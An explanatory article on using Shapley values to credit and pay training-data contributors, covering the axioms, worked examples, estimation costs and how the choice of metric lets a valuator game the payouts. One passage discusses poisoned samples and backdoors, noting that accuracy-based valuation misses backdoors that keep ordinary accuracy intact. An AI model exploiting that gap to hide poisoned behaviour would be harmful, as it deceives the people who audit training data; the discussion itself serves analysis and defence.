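# Limits of Shapley values for crediting training data: the fixed utility, time and harmful samples

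## How the Shapley value divides credit for training data

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a gain among the people who produced it together. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can achieve together. Since 2019, machine learning researchers have applied the rule to training data, the examples from which a model learns. In this application, called Data Shapley, each contributor receives credit equal to the average amount by which their data improves the model.

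Research on Shapley values for training data was concerned with payment from the start. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) wrote *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* while building a data market with a large American hospital. Patients submit part of their medical records, analysts pay to train a model on them, and someone has to decide how much of the money each patient receives. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed the same rule that year in *What is your data worth?* and named it Data Shapley. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits both groups with pioneering the method and reports that it is becoming a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

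### Contributors, coalitions and utility

A contributor, which game theorists would call a "player", is a person or organisation whose data is used in training and who is to receive credit. Contributors may hold different amounts of data. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a data source as any finite collection of labelled examples, so the mathematics is the same for a patient with one record and a hospital with ten thousand.

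A coalition is any subset of the contributors, including the empty set and the full set. The utility of a coalition $S$, written $v(S)$, is a number that measures how well the model would perform if trained only on the data of $S$. It depends on the learning algorithm that turns the data into a model and the metric used to score that model. The metric is usually accuracy on a validation set, a batch of examples kept out of training. The survey *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also lists training loss as an option, which measures the model's errors on the examples it learned from.

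Almost all of these models are hypothetical. Someone who has trained one model on all the data knows only the utility of the full set, and has to retrain or estimate to get the other utilities. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that the Shapley value depends on these counterfactual models being well specified, including the ones trained on very little data.

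The marginal contribution of contributor $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in utility when $i$'s data joins it, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. It depends heavily on who is already in the coalition. A thousand chest X-rays help a model a lot if it has none and very little if it has a million. Since no single marginal contribution can serve as the value of the data, the Shapley value averages $i$'s marginal contributions across coalitions.

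### The formula and its axioms

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gave a description that is easy to calculate with. Line the contributors up in a random order, with every order equally likely, and let them join one at a time. Each receives the marginal contribution they make to those who came before. The value is what they can expect to receive:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

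Here $n$ is the number of contributors, the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of contributors who precede $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same people in front of $i$, so one can group them and sum over coalitions instead:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. It also equals $\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}$, so every coalition size carries the same total weight, $1/n$. The value a contributor adds to an empty pool therefore counts as much as the value they add to everyone else's combined data.

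Why this average and no other? The usual defence runs through four axioms, which Zheng and colleagues state for data sources as follows.

- Efficiency: the values add up to the utility of the full set, less that of the empty set.
- Symmetry: two contributors with equal marginal contributions to every coalition (leaving the two of them out of it) receive equal values.
- Linearity: the value under a weighted sum of utility functions is the same weighted sum of the values.
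- Null player: a contributor who changes the utility of no coalition receives zero.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Anyone who objects to its result for a given utility function therefore has to say which axiom they would drop. Shapley's original list had three axioms; as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives them, the efficiency condition also covers null players.

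Jia and colleagues justify efficiency by arguing that a rational group would expect to share out its full yield. They base symmetry and the null player axiom on the principle that a contributor's share should depend only on how their data affects the utility. Their argument for linearity is more practical, because when one data set serves several applications, each application can compute its own shares and the shares can be added together. Ghorbani and Zou add that performance on a test set is normally a sum over test examples, so a contributor's value for the whole set should be the sum of their values for the individual examples.

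Efficiency, the requirement that the values add up to the total utility, has drawn the most objections. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) relays the argument that this matters little when the utility is accuracy, which is seldom equivalent to money, and that many uses need only a ranking. Someone cleaning a data set wants to know which examples are worst, and multiplying every value by seven would leave their order unchanged. The argument seems right for cleaning but is much weaker for credit, where there is a sum to divide and the shares must add up to it.

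### Three contributors, two of them identical

Suppose A and B hold identical data and C holds something different. Measure utility in points of accuracy above an untrained model, so the empty coalition scores 0. A alone brings 20 points, B alone 20, C alone 10. A and B together still bring 20, because the second copy teaches the model nothing. A with C brings 30, B with C brings 30, and all three bring 30. There are six orders:

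| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Whichever of A and B comes first adds 20 points, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets 10 points of credit. C adds 10 points wherever it comes in the order, so it also gets 10.

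An alternative is the leave-one-out value, the utility lost when one contributor's data is removed from the full set. It needs only one extra training run per contributor. In this example, A and B each get 0 and C gets 10. A and B get nothing because when either is removed, the other still supplies the same data. This leaves 20 of the 30 points uncredited, and a buyer who took the two zeros to mean "worthless" and dropped both data sets would lose two thirds of the model's gain. The leave-one-out value correctly measures what the model would lose if a single contributor withdrew, but it is a poor basis for dividing credit among people whose data overlaps.

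Economists knew long before data markets existed that the Shapley value can differ from a competitive price. In one of Shapley's 1967 examples, some people own right gloves and others own left gloves. A pair is worth a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. With two right gloves and one left, the Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove about 67 cents and each owner of a right glove about 17 cents. In a competitive market, the right gloves would sell for nothing because one of them is surplus. Shapley interpreted the difference as credit for the bargaining power that the oversupplied side of a market still has.

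The example also illustrates linearity. Suppose a second metric measures accuracy on a rare kind of case that only C's data covers, so that any coalition with C scores 30 and any without C scores 0. Under this metric the values are 0, 0 and 30. If the two metrics are weighted equally, the combined values are the averages of the two results, 5, 5 and 20, and we can compute them without going through the six orders again.

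### Semivalues: the same gains with other weights

Leave-one-out and Shapley belong to one family. A semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight of a coalition depends only on its size:

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_{|S|}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right], \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}w_k = 1$$

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) showed in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* that these averages are exactly the values that satisfy Shapley's axioms other than efficiency and never assign a negative value to a contributor who never does harm. The Shapley value is the only efficient one. The Banzhaf value, another member of the family, gives every coalition the same weight whatever its size.

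With A, B and C the Banzhaf value happens to agree with Shapley, at 10 each. A third copy separates them. Let D hold the same data as A and B:

| Rule | Weight of one coalition of size $k$ | A, B and D, each | C | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}$ | 6.7 | 10 | 30 |
| Banzhaf | $2^{1-n}$ | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $k = n-1$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

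A is first among the three copies in a third of all orders, but only a quarter of all coalitions contain neither B nor D, so the Banzhaf values add up to only 25 of the 30 points. Scaling them up by a fifth would close the gap but give C 12 points instead of 10. The choice of weights therefore shifts credit between people with duplicated data and people with unique data, even after rescaling.

Ghorbani and Zou's proposition wrongly derives the Shapley formula, up to a constant factor, from symmetry, additivity and the null player alone. The Banzhaf value meets all three conditions, yet in the same example its values of 5, 5, 5 and 10 are not a multiple of the Shapley values of 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 and 10. Singling out the Shapley value also requires efficiency. This matters to anyone who cites uniqueness to defend a division of credit, because efficiency is the axiom most often dismissed as inessential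 for machine learning. Dubey and colleagues wrote in 1979 that efficiency is a natural requirement when a value describes a fair division, but need not be when it describes something else, such as the prospects of playing a certain role in a game.

### What it costs to compute

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the utility of every coalition, and $n$ contributors form $2^n$ coalitions. Ten contributors form 1,024, twenty form about a million, and fifty form about $10^{15}$. In principle, each non-empty coalition requires its own training run. Lin and colleagues say that computing a single utility takes from hours to months with large models.

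Sampling avoids the need to train on every subset of contributors. The method draws a random order of contributors, adds their data one by one, retrains the model at each step and records the gain. It repeats this with new orders until each contributor's average gain settles. The number of orders needed grows slowly with the number of contributors. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, cite a bound of $\frac{r^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2n}{\delta}$ random orders, where $n$ is the number of contributors, $r$ is the range over which marginal contributions can vary, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it for any contributor. With a range of 30 accuracy points, an error of one point and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 3,000 orders for twenty contributors and 3,400 for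 fifty, or roughly 60,000 and 170,000 trainings. For fifty contributors, that is far fewer than the $10^{15}$ trainings needed to cover every subset, but still far more than anyone would do for a large model.

Several shortcuts reduce the amount of retraining. Ghorbani and Zou stop adding contributors in a given order once the model's score is close to that of the full set, and record a contribution of zero for the rest in that order. In their paper on efficient valuation, Jia and colleagues estimate the differences between contributors from measurements of randomly drawn coalitions, which reduces the number of evaluations from the order of $n^2\log n$ to $n(\log n)^2$. In-Run Data Shapley, a method from 2025, adds up values over the update steps of one actual training run, so it needs no retraining.

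KNN-Shapley instead replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the $K$ training examples most similar to it. This classifier has no training phase to repeat, and an added example affects the answer only if it is among those $K$. The difference between any two training examples' marginal contributions can therefore take only a few values, whatever the coalition. Jia and colleagues used this to build an exact algorithm that sorts the examples by distance and finds all $N$ Shapley values in time proportional to $N\log N$. They tested their methods on up to ten million examples.

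Using these values to pay people has two limitations. They are exact only for the nearest-neighbour classifier, so applying them to a neural network assumes that the same data helps both models. The fast algorithm also treats each example as a separate player. If contributors instead add or withdraw many examples as a block, the computing time for exact values grows like $M^K$ for $M$ contributors and $K$ neighbours, which is practical only for very small $K$. The utility itself can also be revised. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) replaced the original utility with one they consider more natural. It requires the same amount of computation and was better at detecting mislabelled examples on most of their data sets.

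### Three limits that faster computation does not remove

*ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, February 2026) names three structural limits of Shapley-based valuation, leaving aside the amount of computation it requires. The paper focuses on expert data, such as clinical records and research results. It argues for these limits in a few sentences before presenting its own method, which weights training samples by their source and age as well as by their effect on the model.

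They first object that Shapley methods assume a fixed utility function, such as model accuracy, while scientific contributions have different kinds of value in different fields. They also object that the methods ignore time, so a foundational result from fifty years ago and an incremental experiment from yesterday receive the same credit if their marginal contributions are the same. The methods also ignore the quality of a source, so a poisoned sample, altered or inserted to damage the model or give it a hidden behaviour, gets a positive value if it happens to reduce training loss.

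A complaint about the Shapley value may concern the averaging rule or the numbers that go into it, and the two need different remedies. Diehl and Wilson note that the axioms secure a kind of equity within a given game but do little to show that it was the right game. A fault in the game calls for a better utility function, while fixing a fault in the rule means giving up an axiom, and with it the argument that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies them all.

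The fixed-utility problem comes mostly from the inputs to the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou wrote that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the metric and the rest of the data, and they thought this desirable. The rule accepts any utility function and, because it is linear, a weighted mixture of several, but someone has to choose the weights. Credit for A, B and C changed from 10, 10, 10 to 5, 5, 20 when the rare cases were given half the weight, and nothing in the four axioms favours one half over one tenth. Part of the problem goes deeper than the choice of metric. Shapley observed in 1967 that describing a coalition's worth by a single number assumes that players measure utility on the same scale and can transfer it freely among themselves, in effect that there is money. A chemist and a radiologist who want different things from the same model do not obviously share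 such a scale.

The objection about time is different because it applies to the Shapley rule itself. If old data has gone stale, its marginal contributions on a validation set of recent cases will fall, and so will its Shapley value. Zahn and colleagues' example excludes this by stipulating equal marginal contributions. The remaining objection is that two contributors should be paid differently even though their data adds the same amount to every coalition, which symmetry forbids. If B copied A's data a year after A collected it, the values are still 10 and 10, because B arrives before A in half of the six orders, even though that could not have happened. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, attribute the problem to this uniform average over all orders, which treats the players as interchangeable. Zheng and colleagues likewise call symmetry the key limitation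 wherever data arrives in sequence or derives from other data. A better metric would not help A unless someone wrote the dates into the utility function by hand.

The complaint about poisoned samples combines two claims. The first, that the rule ignores who sent a sample, is true and again follows from symmetry: equal effects earn equal credit, whatever the sender's record. The second, that a poisoned sample earns a positive value, depends on the utility function. In Zahn and colleagues' example, the sample reduces training loss, so the problem is real if training loss is the utility, though few people dividing credit would choose that metric. The result differs when the utility is accuracy on clean validation examples. Ghorbani and Zou mixed mislabelled examples into three data sets and found that their values were among the lowest each time. Backdoors are harder to detect this way. A backdoor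 is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. It leaves ordinary accuracy largely intact, so a utility function based on that accuracy does not capture the damage.

Even with a good metric, the Shapley value can give positive credit to data that makes the final model worse, because it weights every coalition size equally. Suppose contributor E's data alone brings 30 points and F's alone brings 10, but together they bring 28 because F's data interferes with E's. The deployed model, trained on both, is two points worse for including F's data, so F's leave-one-out value is minus 2. The Shapley value averages the 10-point gain from adding F's data to an empty pool with the 2-point loss from adding it to E's, and credits F with 4.

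## Choosing the utility function

The four axioms apply only after someone has decided how to train a model on each coalition's data, which cases to test it on and how to count its errors. Contributor F's credit depended on these decisions. F received 4 points for data that made the deployed model worse, because a hypothetical model trained on F's data alone would have been 10 points better than an untrained one.

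### What a fixed utility fixes

Diehl and Wilson write the utility as $v(S) = V(\mathcal{A}(S))$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm and $V$ the metric. *Local Shapley* (2026) states the usual assumption that the training procedure and its settings stay the same for every coalition, so utilities differ only because the data differ. This is unrealistic for small coalitions, because a team with fifty patient records would not have used a procedure designed for a hundred thousand.

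The choice of metric determines how much each kind of error counts. Accuracy gives a missed tumour and a false alarm the same weight, though few doctors would consider them equally serious. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that changing the validation set also changes the Shapley values.

Diehl and Wilson's earlier workshop paper, *The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation* (2025), points out that many of these decisions lie outside the machine learning task. A team that only wants a good model can avoid them by training a few candidates on all the data and keeping the best. To compute Shapley values, the team would also need to know how much better that model is than the others and how a model trained on only twelve records, for example, would have performed.

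### Two metrics that agree on every model

Suppose three new contributors, again called A, B and C, supply data for a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Mean squared error is the average of the squared prediction errors. Its square root is also a standard metric, with the advantage that it is in days.

| Trained on data from | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
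| Nobody | 100 | 10 |
| A | 49 | 7 |
| B | 64 | 8 |
| C | 81 | 9 |
| A and B | 36 | 6 |
| A and C | 9 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |

Both metrics rank the eight models in the same order, so they lead to the same choice of model, but they lead to different payments. When the utility is the fall in squared error, A removes 51 units of error in the third of the orders where it comes first. In a sixth of the orders A follows only B and removes 28, in another sixth A follows only C and removes 72, and in the remaining third A comes last and removes nothing. A's value is therefore $51/3 + 28/6 + 72/6 = 33.7$. The same calculation with the square roots gives $3/3 + 2/6 + 6/6 = 2.33$.

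| Utility | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in squared error (total 99) | 33.7 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| Fall in its square root (total 9) | 2.33 | 2.83 | 3.83 |
| Share of \$900, by squared error | \$306 | \$274 | \$320 |
| Share of \$900, by square root | \$233 | \$283 | \$383 |

A is ahead of B in the first row and behind B in the second. A's data is the most useful on its own, when the errors are still large, and squaring inflates large errors. Going from no data to A's data accounts for over half of the total fall in squared error but only a third of the fall in its square root.

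Because Shapley values are linear in the utility, we can easily work out how much another scale could change the payments. Any increasing rescaling of the error is equivalent to dividing the pot into prizes, each of which a coalition wins by bringing the squared error down to a certain level. If the whole \$900 were a single prize for reaching one level, the Shapley values would be as follows.

| Squared error needed to win | A | B | C |
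|---|---|---|---|
| 81 or less | \$300 | \$300 | \$300 |
| 64 or less | \$450 | \$450 | \$0 |
| 49 or less | \$600 | \$150 | \$150 |
| 36 or less | \$300 | \$300 | \$300 |
| 9 or less | \$150 | \$150 | \$600 |
| 1 or less | \$0 | \$450 | \$450 |

The two divisions differ only because paying by squared error puts about 35% of the pot on the last two levels, while paying by its root puts 56% there. A scale that put nearly everything on the level of 49 would give A almost \$600, and one that put nearly everything on the level of 1 would give A almost nothing. A hospital that can plan its beds only if predictions are typically within a day has a good reason to use the second scale and pay only for the last step.

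### Choices that the learning task leaves open

Diehl and Wilson define three "ambiguity sets", each a collection of utility functions that an analyst could defend for the same task.

One set covers small coalitions. It holds the metric constant and lets the learning algorithm vary wherever a coalition has fewer than $k_{\min}$ members:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{small}}(k_{\min}) = \{\,V\circ\mathcal{A}' \;:\; \mathcal{A}'(S)=\mathcal{A}(S)\ \text{whenever}\ |S|\ge k_{\min}\,\}$$

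In their example, an analyst fits an ordinary linear regression to 1,000 records with 100 variables and uses Data Shapley to divide the resulting profit. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution. The analyst could switch to a regularised regression, which penalises large coefficients, because it would be a sensible choice for 80 records. Or the analyst could argue that no method would have helped with so few records and score those coalitions as untrained. Data Shapley gives every coalition size the same weight, so about a tenth of the weight falls on coalitions for which the original regression has no unique solution. Sometimes the treatment of small coalitions is a software default that nobody notices. OpenDataVal, a data valuation package, by default ignores coalitions with fewer than five observations, whatever the data set or algorithm.

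In the hospital example, suppose a single contributor's data is too little to train on, so that A, B or C alone scores the same as no data. The payments to A, B and C by squared error then change from \$306, \$274 and \$320 to \$235, \$271 and \$394. A falls to last place again, this time without a change of metric.

Another set contains every strictly increasing transformation of the score, $V'(\theta) = f(V(\theta))$, where $\theta$ is a trained model. Squared error and its root belong to the same set, as do all the scales in the table of prizes, provided every level carries some money. Diehl and Wilson consider this set natural for regression, where analysts commonly use the training loss as the metric. Minimising a loss selects the same model as minimising its square root, so the training objective does not determine which of them measures worth.

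The remaining set concerns the cost of errors in classification. A classifier trained on $S$ has a true positive rate $T(S)$, the share of real cases it finds, and a false positive rate $F(S)$, the share of other cases it flags by mistake. The net benefit is

$$\mathrm{NB}(p;S) = T(S) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F(S), \qquad p\in[a,b]$$

At $p=0.5$ the two rates count equally, and at $p=0.6$ the false positive rate counts one and a half times as much as the true positive rate. Suppose G's data has a Shapley value of 12 points on the true positive rate and 6 on the false positive rate, while H's has 8 and 3. G's data is then worth 6 points and H's 5 at $p=0.5$, but G's is worth 3 and H's 3.5 at $p=0.6$.

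The cost ratio differs from the other two because changing it can also change which model is best. Two people who disagree about $p$ disagree about what the model is for, so calling their choice arbitrary seems a little harsh. But Diehl and Wilson complain that people seldom discuss the choice. They adopt accuracy or some other default, which also sets the cost ratio.

### How much the values move

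Diehl and Wilson tested all this on three classification tasks and two regression tasks, preferring data about medical and social outcomes. They used logistic regression for the former and ridge regression, a regularised linear model, for the latter. In each experiment they changed one choice and kept the others as they were:

- They scored coalitions below some threshold as untrained, with thresholds up to a tenth of the data set.
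- For regression, they replaced mean squared error with its root.
- For classification, they tried 100 cost ratios with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.6.

They then measured the gap between each training example's highest and lowest payouts, as a multiple of the average payout. In the credit data, the choice of threshold for small coalitions changed the median example's payout by about five times the average, and some examples' payouts by up to fifteen times. In every data set, most examples' payouts varied at least somewhat, though some hardly changed.

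An average payout is the model's total gain divided by the number of examples. If that gain is small, or if large positive and negative values nearly cancel, five average payouts may correspond to a tiny change in accuracy, but they are still five times what the average contributor gets. The gaps also don't disappear when one person owns many examples. Diehl and Wilson drew 100 random groups, each with a tenth of the data, and the groups' combined payouts shifted too.

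The choice of utility function also affected the rankings. When a filter dropped the lowest-valued 10% of the data, this choice determined whether between 2% and 5% of examples were kept, which is substantial given how little the filter removes.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, independently found the same sensitivity with a different set of metrics. They used logistic regression to value 100 training examples from each of eight classification data sets, with the same random orders for every metric so that sampling noise would not be mistaken for a difference between metrics. Their comparisons included accuracy against F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and accuracy against log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. The table gives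 Kendall correlations between the resulting rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Data set | Accuracy and F1: Shapley | Accuracy and F1: Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss: Shapley | Accuracy and log-loss: Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
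| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

Accuracy and F1 are both ordinary ways to score a classifier, but on the credit data their rankings have a correlation of −0.47, which means that nearly three quarters of all pairs of examples swap places. On the breast data, the ranking appears stable when checked only against F1, but not when checked against log-loss.

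The evidence is mixed on whether the Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally, is less sensitive to the choice of utility than the Shapley value. Tamine and colleagues report that it is usually the most robust, and the first two columns of numbers support this for every data set except Pol. With log-loss, however, it is less stable than the Shapley value on five of the eight data sets, although the difference is negligible on the heart data. Diehl and Wilson found that Banzhaf rankings were much steadier than Shapley rankings when they changed the handling of small coalitions, but about as unstable when they rescaled the score or changed the cost ratio. In the hospital example, the Banzhaf value also ranks A above B with squared error (37.75 to 34.25) but below B with the root of squared error (2.75 to 3.25).

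The weights explain a good part of this. Most coalitions are medium-sized because there are more ways to form them. With 100 examples, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions with 40 to 59 members, while Shapley gives those sizes 20%. Coalitions with fewer than ten members carry practically no Banzhaf weight, so their scores hardly affect the result. But changing the metric affects coalitions of every size, so Banzhaf helps there only if the two metrics agree about medium-sized coalitions. Tamine and colleagues found that they do on the Titanic data, where the two rates underlying accuracy and F1 agree most for medium-sized coalitions and less for small and large ones.

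Tamine and colleagues also replaced logistic regression with a small neural network while keeping accuracy as the metric. They conclude that this changes the rankings less than changing the metric does. For the Shapley value, their figures support that on only one of four data sets, the Titanic data. There the Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.71 for the change of algorithm and −0.20 for the switch from accuracy to F1. On the breast data the change of algorithm had the larger effect, with a correlation of 0.62 against 0.99, and on the heart and wind data the two changes had similar effects. The neural network figures are noisy, with standard errors of up to 0.21, so perhaps the safest reading is that both choices can affect the rankings.

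### Searching for a favourable utility

So far the valuator, the person who calculates the values, has been honest but unsure. Diehl and Wilson also ask what a dishonest valuator could do. They call a set of utility functions gameable if the valuator can find the one that most favours a chosen group with little more work than calculating the values. Formally, the number of extra utility evaluations may grow only polynomially with the size of the data set. When the valuator estimates the values by sampling, the search may also miss the best choice by a small tolerance with a small probability.

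When several metrics are defensible, a valuator can try them all and report the one that gives the most favorable result. If the valuator has kept the trained models, scoring them again with another metric takes little extra computation. Diehl and Wilson regard this selective reporting as among the simplest manipulations and the hardest to detect. Outsiders see only the reported metric, which is defensible on its own.

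The set of possible cost ratios is infinite but even easier to search. Shapley values are linear in the utility, so a group's total value under net benefit is a straight-line function of $p/(1-p)$ and reaches its highest and lowest points at the ends of the permitted range. Someone who wants to favour G over everyone else only has to check $p=0.5$ and $p=0.6$.

Small coalitions look harder, because the valuator could choose a different treatment for every size. Three possible treatments for each of ten sizes make 59,049 combinations. But the group's total is a sum over coalitions, and each coalition's utility enters it once. With the weights $w$ of a semivalue, a coalition of size $k$ that includes $l$ of the group's $g$ members enters with the coefficient

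$$l\,w_{k-1} - (g-l)\,w_k$$

A higher score for a coalition raises its members' Shapley values and lowers everyone else's. The treatment of one coalition size doesn't affect the others, so the valuator can choose the best treatment for pairs, then for triples, and so on, which takes thirty checks. In the hospital example, scoring lone contributors as untrained lowers A's value by a third of the 51 units that A's data removes by itself. A regains a sixth of B's 36 units and a sixth of C's 19, so its value falls by 7.8 units overall.

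Rescaling the utility with an increasing function $f$ cannot change how leave-one-out ranks the contributors. After rescaling, contributor $i$'s leave-one-out value is $f(V_N) - f(V_{N\setminus i})$, where $V_N$ is the score of the model trained on everyone's data and $V_{N\setminus i}$ is the score without contributor $i$. The first term is the same for everybody, so the ranking depends only on the second, and an increasing $f$ keeps those scores in the same order. For example, A, B and C have leave-one-out values of 0, 8 and 35 by squared error and 0, 2 and 5 by its square root. The treatment of small coalitions does not matter either, because leave-one-out uses only the full set and the sets with one contributor missing.

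Switching between squared error and its root preserves only the ranking of the leave-one-out values. If the values of A, B and C were scaled to share \$900, B would get \$167 under squared error and \$257 under its root. The values also remain sensitive to the cost ratio and to any other real change of metric. A gets nothing, like the owners of identical data discussed earlier. Leave-one-out is most useful as a check, because it takes little enough computation for an honest valuator to repeat it under many specifications, though a dishonest one can do the same to find a favourable result.

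### Keeping the purposes apart

Because Shapley values are linear in the utility, nobody has to settle on a single metric. Values for diagnosis, scheduling and research can be computed separately and mixed afterwards. In the earlier example, where only C held data on rare cases, a weight of $w$ on those cases gives A and B $10(1-w)$ points each and C $10+20w$, so anyone can see that raising $w$ by 0.1 moves two points to C.

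Tamine and colleagues turn this idea into a measure of robustness. They plot each training example as a point, with its value under one metric on the horizontal axis and its value under another on the vertical axis. Each weighting of the two metrics corresponds to a direction in this plane, and projecting the points onto that direction ranks the examples. As the direction turns, pairs of examples swap places in the ranking. The measure, $R_p$, is the average angle the direction must turn before $p$ pairs have swapped, divided by $\pi/4$, the largest possible average. An $R_p$ near 1 means that the ranking barely depends on the weights. Once the values are known, computing $R_p$ takes no further training.

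The results vary widely between data sets. For mixtures of squared and absolute error, $R_{500}$ for the Shapley value was 0.99 on diabetes data and on house prices in Ames, Iowa, but 0.72 on house prices in California. On the first two data sets, the choice between the two errors would matter little to a consortium that only needed a ranking. On the credit data, $R_{500}$ was 0.08 for the family of metrics that includes accuracy and F1. F1 fits this scheme only approximately because it is a ratio, and log-loss does not fit at all.

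For payment, $R_p$ has two drawbacks. It measures changes in rank order but ignores amounts. In the hospital example, C ranks first under both metrics but gets \$320 under one and \$383 under the other. For the classification metrics, $R_p$ also averages over every direction on the circle, including negative weights that nobody would propose. People dividing money may be better off agreeing on a plausible range of weights and comparing each contributor's payouts at the two ends. With two metrics and a fixed conversion from value to money, each contributor's payout changes linearly between those ends.

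Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Shapley Computation*, propose keeping the values in a matrix with a row for each contributor and a column for each task. Earlier methods usually keep only the sum of the columns, which discards the information about who helped with which task. When a new task arrives, their method, D-Shap, estimates its column as a weighted average of the columns for the most similar tasks. Two tasks are similar if the model draws on the training data in a similar way for both. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, this means they have much the same neighbours. If the utility changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between tasks, and all the tasks in the average are within distance $\varepsilon$ of the new one, each estimated value is off by at most $2L\varepsilon$.

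D-Shap was tested on five kinds of model. It estimated a new column in less than five thousandths of a second, while the thorough sampling used as a reference took between half an hour and more than two days. Its rank correlations with that reference were 0.91 for nearest neighbours, 0.87 for a support vector machine, 0.80 for decision trees and 0.75 for an image classifier, but only 0.53 for a graph neural network, which learns from links between examples. Each new task in these experiments was a single held-out example, so the results show that D-Shap can carry values over from one handwritten digit to another. Carrying them over from toxicology to radiology would be a much bigger step, and the error bound guarantees nothing when the nearest known task is far away.

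Multiplying a matrix of exact values by a set of weights gives exactly the Shapley values for the weighted utility, so the result has the drawbacks of any sum. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, describe the problem this causes for a buyer who picks the examples with the highest values. Two examples may have the same total even though one helps with a class the buyer has already covered and the other with a class still missing. The paper's remedy is to compute values for simple pieces of the utility, such as a correct answer on one validation case, and to combine them so that further help with a well-covered case counts for less. Simply averaging these values would return ordinary Data Shapley. The remedy makes sense for choosing data, but it does not give an amount to be paid to each contributor, because what an example adds to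 the selection depends on what the buyer has already picked.

### Who sets the weights

A fixed utility can be a weighted mixture that includes any number of fields, so Zahn and colleagues overstate the mathematical limit when they object that it cannot express what data is worth in different fields. Their objection is harder to dismiss in practice, because most valuations use a single metric, and there is some evidence that this ignores other kinds of contributions.

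*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) studies federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without exchanging their raw data. Each party gets four separate scores, for its contribution to the model's accuracy, equal treatment of groups, stability under random noise and resistance to inputs designed to fool the model. The rank correlation between the accuracy score and each of the others stayed between −0.08 and 0.08 with 20 parties, and ranged from −0.39 to 0.31 with four.

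Noise probably explains some of this independence. The scores varied a lot between runs, and noisy scores correlate weakly even when the quantities behind them are related. In half of the experiments, all parties held random draws from the same data, so there was little difference between them to measure. But noise probably doesn't explain all of it, because when four parties held different kinds of data, the two robustness scores correlated with each other above 0.5, while their correlations with accuracy were weak or negative. Pejo concludes that a reward based on accuracy alone may penalise parties that the model's other qualities depend on, and leaves combining the four scores into one reward to future work.

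None of the replies in this section determines which weights to use. Linearity gives the consequences of each set of weights, robustness measures show how much the results depend on them, and the matrix makes it possible to try others with little computation. The matrix's columns may also be in units that can't be compared directly, such as days of error and percentage points. In the hospital example, measuring error in squared days instead of days can reverse the order of two contributors.

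Sometimes customers' willingness to pay can set the weights for different uses. If a hospital pays for a model's diagnostic use and a drug company pays for its chemical use, each payment can be divided according to the Shapley values for that use. This avoids having to compare a chemist's gain with a radiologist's. The method doesn't work when customers pay one subscription for everything, and it gives no credit for uses without a paying customer, including much of basic science.

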